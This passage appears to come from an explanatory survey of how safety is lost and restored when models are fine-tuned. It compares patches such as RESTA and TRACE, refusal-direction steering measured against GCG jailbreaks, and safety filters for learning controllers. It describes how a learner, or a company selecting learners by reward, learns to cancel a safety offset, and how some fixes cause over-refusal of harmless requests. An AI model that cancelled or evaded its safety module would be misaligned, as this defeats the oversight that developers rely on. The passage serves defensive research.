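| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.6%, 67.3% | 1.8%, 66.9% | 3.8%, 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4%, 69.8% | 4.6%, 57.9% | 4.5%, 64.4% |

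RESTA's trade-off between safety and ability was reasonable on Llama 2 7B but very poor on Gemma. SafeDelta made the Llama 2 models much safer, but on three of the four Llama models it removed more than half of the maths accuracy that the fine-tuning was meant to improve. One explanation for such losses, from *LSSF* (2026), is that the difference between a safe and an unsafe model also contains a component that suppresses general ability. *LSSF* therefore extracts a small set of safety directions and adds only those.

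A company that fine-tunes models for many customers also doesn't know which of them uploaded harmful data. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied RESTA to a malicious customer's model and an honest customer's model at a range of strengths, and found none that suited both. As they raised the strength, the malicious customer's model went from 10.5% safe replies to 74.4%, but the honest customer's model fell from 50.4% to 6.3% on summarising dialogues.

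*TRACE* trains a better patch in advance. The researchers switch the patch off and fine-tune the model a little on harmful and ordinary examples, as a customer might. They then freeze the model, switch the patch on, and train only the patch to restore refusals without spoiling ordinary answers. They repeat these steps as the model gets steadily worse. The model never adapts to the patch, because it is fine-tuned only while the patch is off.

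On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, the finished patch raised the share of safe replies to at least 94% in all twelve tests with harmful or mixed training data, and task scores changed by at most 1.7 points. The patch still worked after 30 passes through the harmful data. These results are much better than RESTA's, but a model that refused every sensitive question would also do well on this safety test. The researchers leave for future work finer judgements about what to refuse and attackers who adapt to the patch.

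Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair a model without any training. They take the direction r that represents refusal in the original model and write it into one layer of the fine-tuned model. For a layer output h, the new output is

h′ = h + α × (r · Πh) × r

where Π keeps only the part of h that is typical of harmful prompts and α sets the strength. On harmless prompts, that part should be small and the output should barely change.

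The researchers tested five public models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for jailbreak text, fell from 66% to 1% on a finance version of Gemma 2 9B, but only from 66% to 43% on a law version of Llama 2 7B. No model lost more than 5 points on any of five general tests, and refusals of ordinary instructions rose by at most 1.3 points. The researchers tuned the settings for each model, so a developer with a new model would have to do the same.

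The formula also suggests that this repair would fail if harmful training had removed the refusal signal from h entirely, because the correction amplifies whatever signal remains after fine-tuning, in proportion to its size. In the medical version of Llama 2, about three quarters of the signal remained, and the loss came from earlier layers.

Some models need even less. Guo and colleagues found that 50 safety examples could restore a model's safety after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, adding a fixed prefix cut the success rate of harmful requests from 60% to 2% in a model with extensive safety training, but only from 86% to 35% in a model with less.

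### A learner that has never met its filter

The argument against adding the safety module after training is that the learner may not know how to act under it. A filter changes the effects of the learner's proposed actions, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that the learner should train on the filtered system it will control. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because robot policies then learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. The optimality proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* also concerns a policy that trains with the filter it will later use.

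The maze drone allows a direct test. Findeisen and colleagues, whose safety layer kept the drone off the walls, also trained policies without the layer and added it afterwards. These are the flights, out of 108, that reached the goal:

| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained without layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 90 | 60 |
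| 20,000 | 90 | 90 | 102 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 102 |

With the smallest training set, adding the layer after training led to 30 fewer arrivals. At one bend, the layer brought the drone to a standstill. Its sensor readings then stayed the same, so the policy kept proposing the same acceleration and the layer kept reducing it to zero. The policy trained with the layer proposed a similar forward acceleration there but a different sideways one, and the layer let through enough of the forward acceleration to keep the drone moving.

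The disadvantage disappeared with more data. Adding the layer after training gave slightly better results in the lower rows, but this may be noise, since each figure comes from three training runs and the policy trained with the layer did worse with 20,000 examples than with 10,000. None of the flights in the table hit a wall, but on 72 further mazes, the policy trained on 10,000 examples hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights when flown without the layer. Adding the layer prevented all 18 collisions, but again fewer flights arrived overall.

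These policies had copied an expert that stayed within the layer's limits, so nothing in their training rewarded exceeding those limits. A policy trained without the layer on a reward for speed might propose actions much further outside the limits and perform worse when the layer corrects them.

Whether it is better to add the safety module before or after training therefore depends on the module. The learner cannot undo a sound filter through the actions it proposes, so training with the filter in place does not weaken its protection and can teach the learner to work within it. If the module instead adds an offset to the learner's actions, training with it in place teaches the learner to cancel the offset.

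### When learning continues

Keeping an offset out of training removes the pressure to cancel it, but only for that round of training. Deployed language models need continual adaptation to new tasks (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, 2026), and each round puts safety at risk again. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. Afterwards, both models complied with more harmful requests, and the size of the increase depended on the task order, especially on which task came last.

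*SafeGene* (2026) proposes a reusable safety adapter for models that developers update repeatedly. The equivalent for the vehicle is to detach the module before each round of training and reattach it afterward, which gives a speed of 3 every time. This routine can also correct the mistake of leaving the module on during training. Five training steps with the module on raise the command to 6.34, but five more with it off lower the command to 5.44, and the car then drives at 3.44 with the module on.

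Detaching the module isn't always possible, because a company that releases a model's weights can't control how other people train them. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers of image models to test whether a suppressed concept stays suppressed after later fine-tuning. They found that some attention heads, small units inside the network, change little in ordinary fine-tuning and tend to return to their original behaviour. Their method puts the suppression outside those heads, and they report that this makes it last longer.

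Detaching the module is a more immediate problem for a car that learns from its own driving, because the car could then drive at speed 5 while it learns. Its engineers would have to keep the module active while the car drives but keep it out of the learner's updates, as Q-learning does when the software records executed speeds.

Even then, choosing which model to deploy can reintroduce cancellation. Suppose three learners are trained without the offset and output commands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5. With the module attached, their rewards are −6.25, −4 and −2.25, so a company that picks the highest-scoring learner picks the one that best offsets the module. If the company then trains new variants of that learner and selects again in the same way, it is running an evolution strategy with the module present, and the command will climb toward 7.

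Developers can also include safety examples in every round of training, but the model may then refuse more harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000. When Mistral trained on the answers in those safety examples, the success rate of harmful requests fell to 51 points below the original model's, but refusals of harmless requests that looked dangerous rose by 53 points. When it trained to match the original model's logits on the same examples, the success rate of harmful requests fell by 5 points and refusals of the harmless ones rose by 5.
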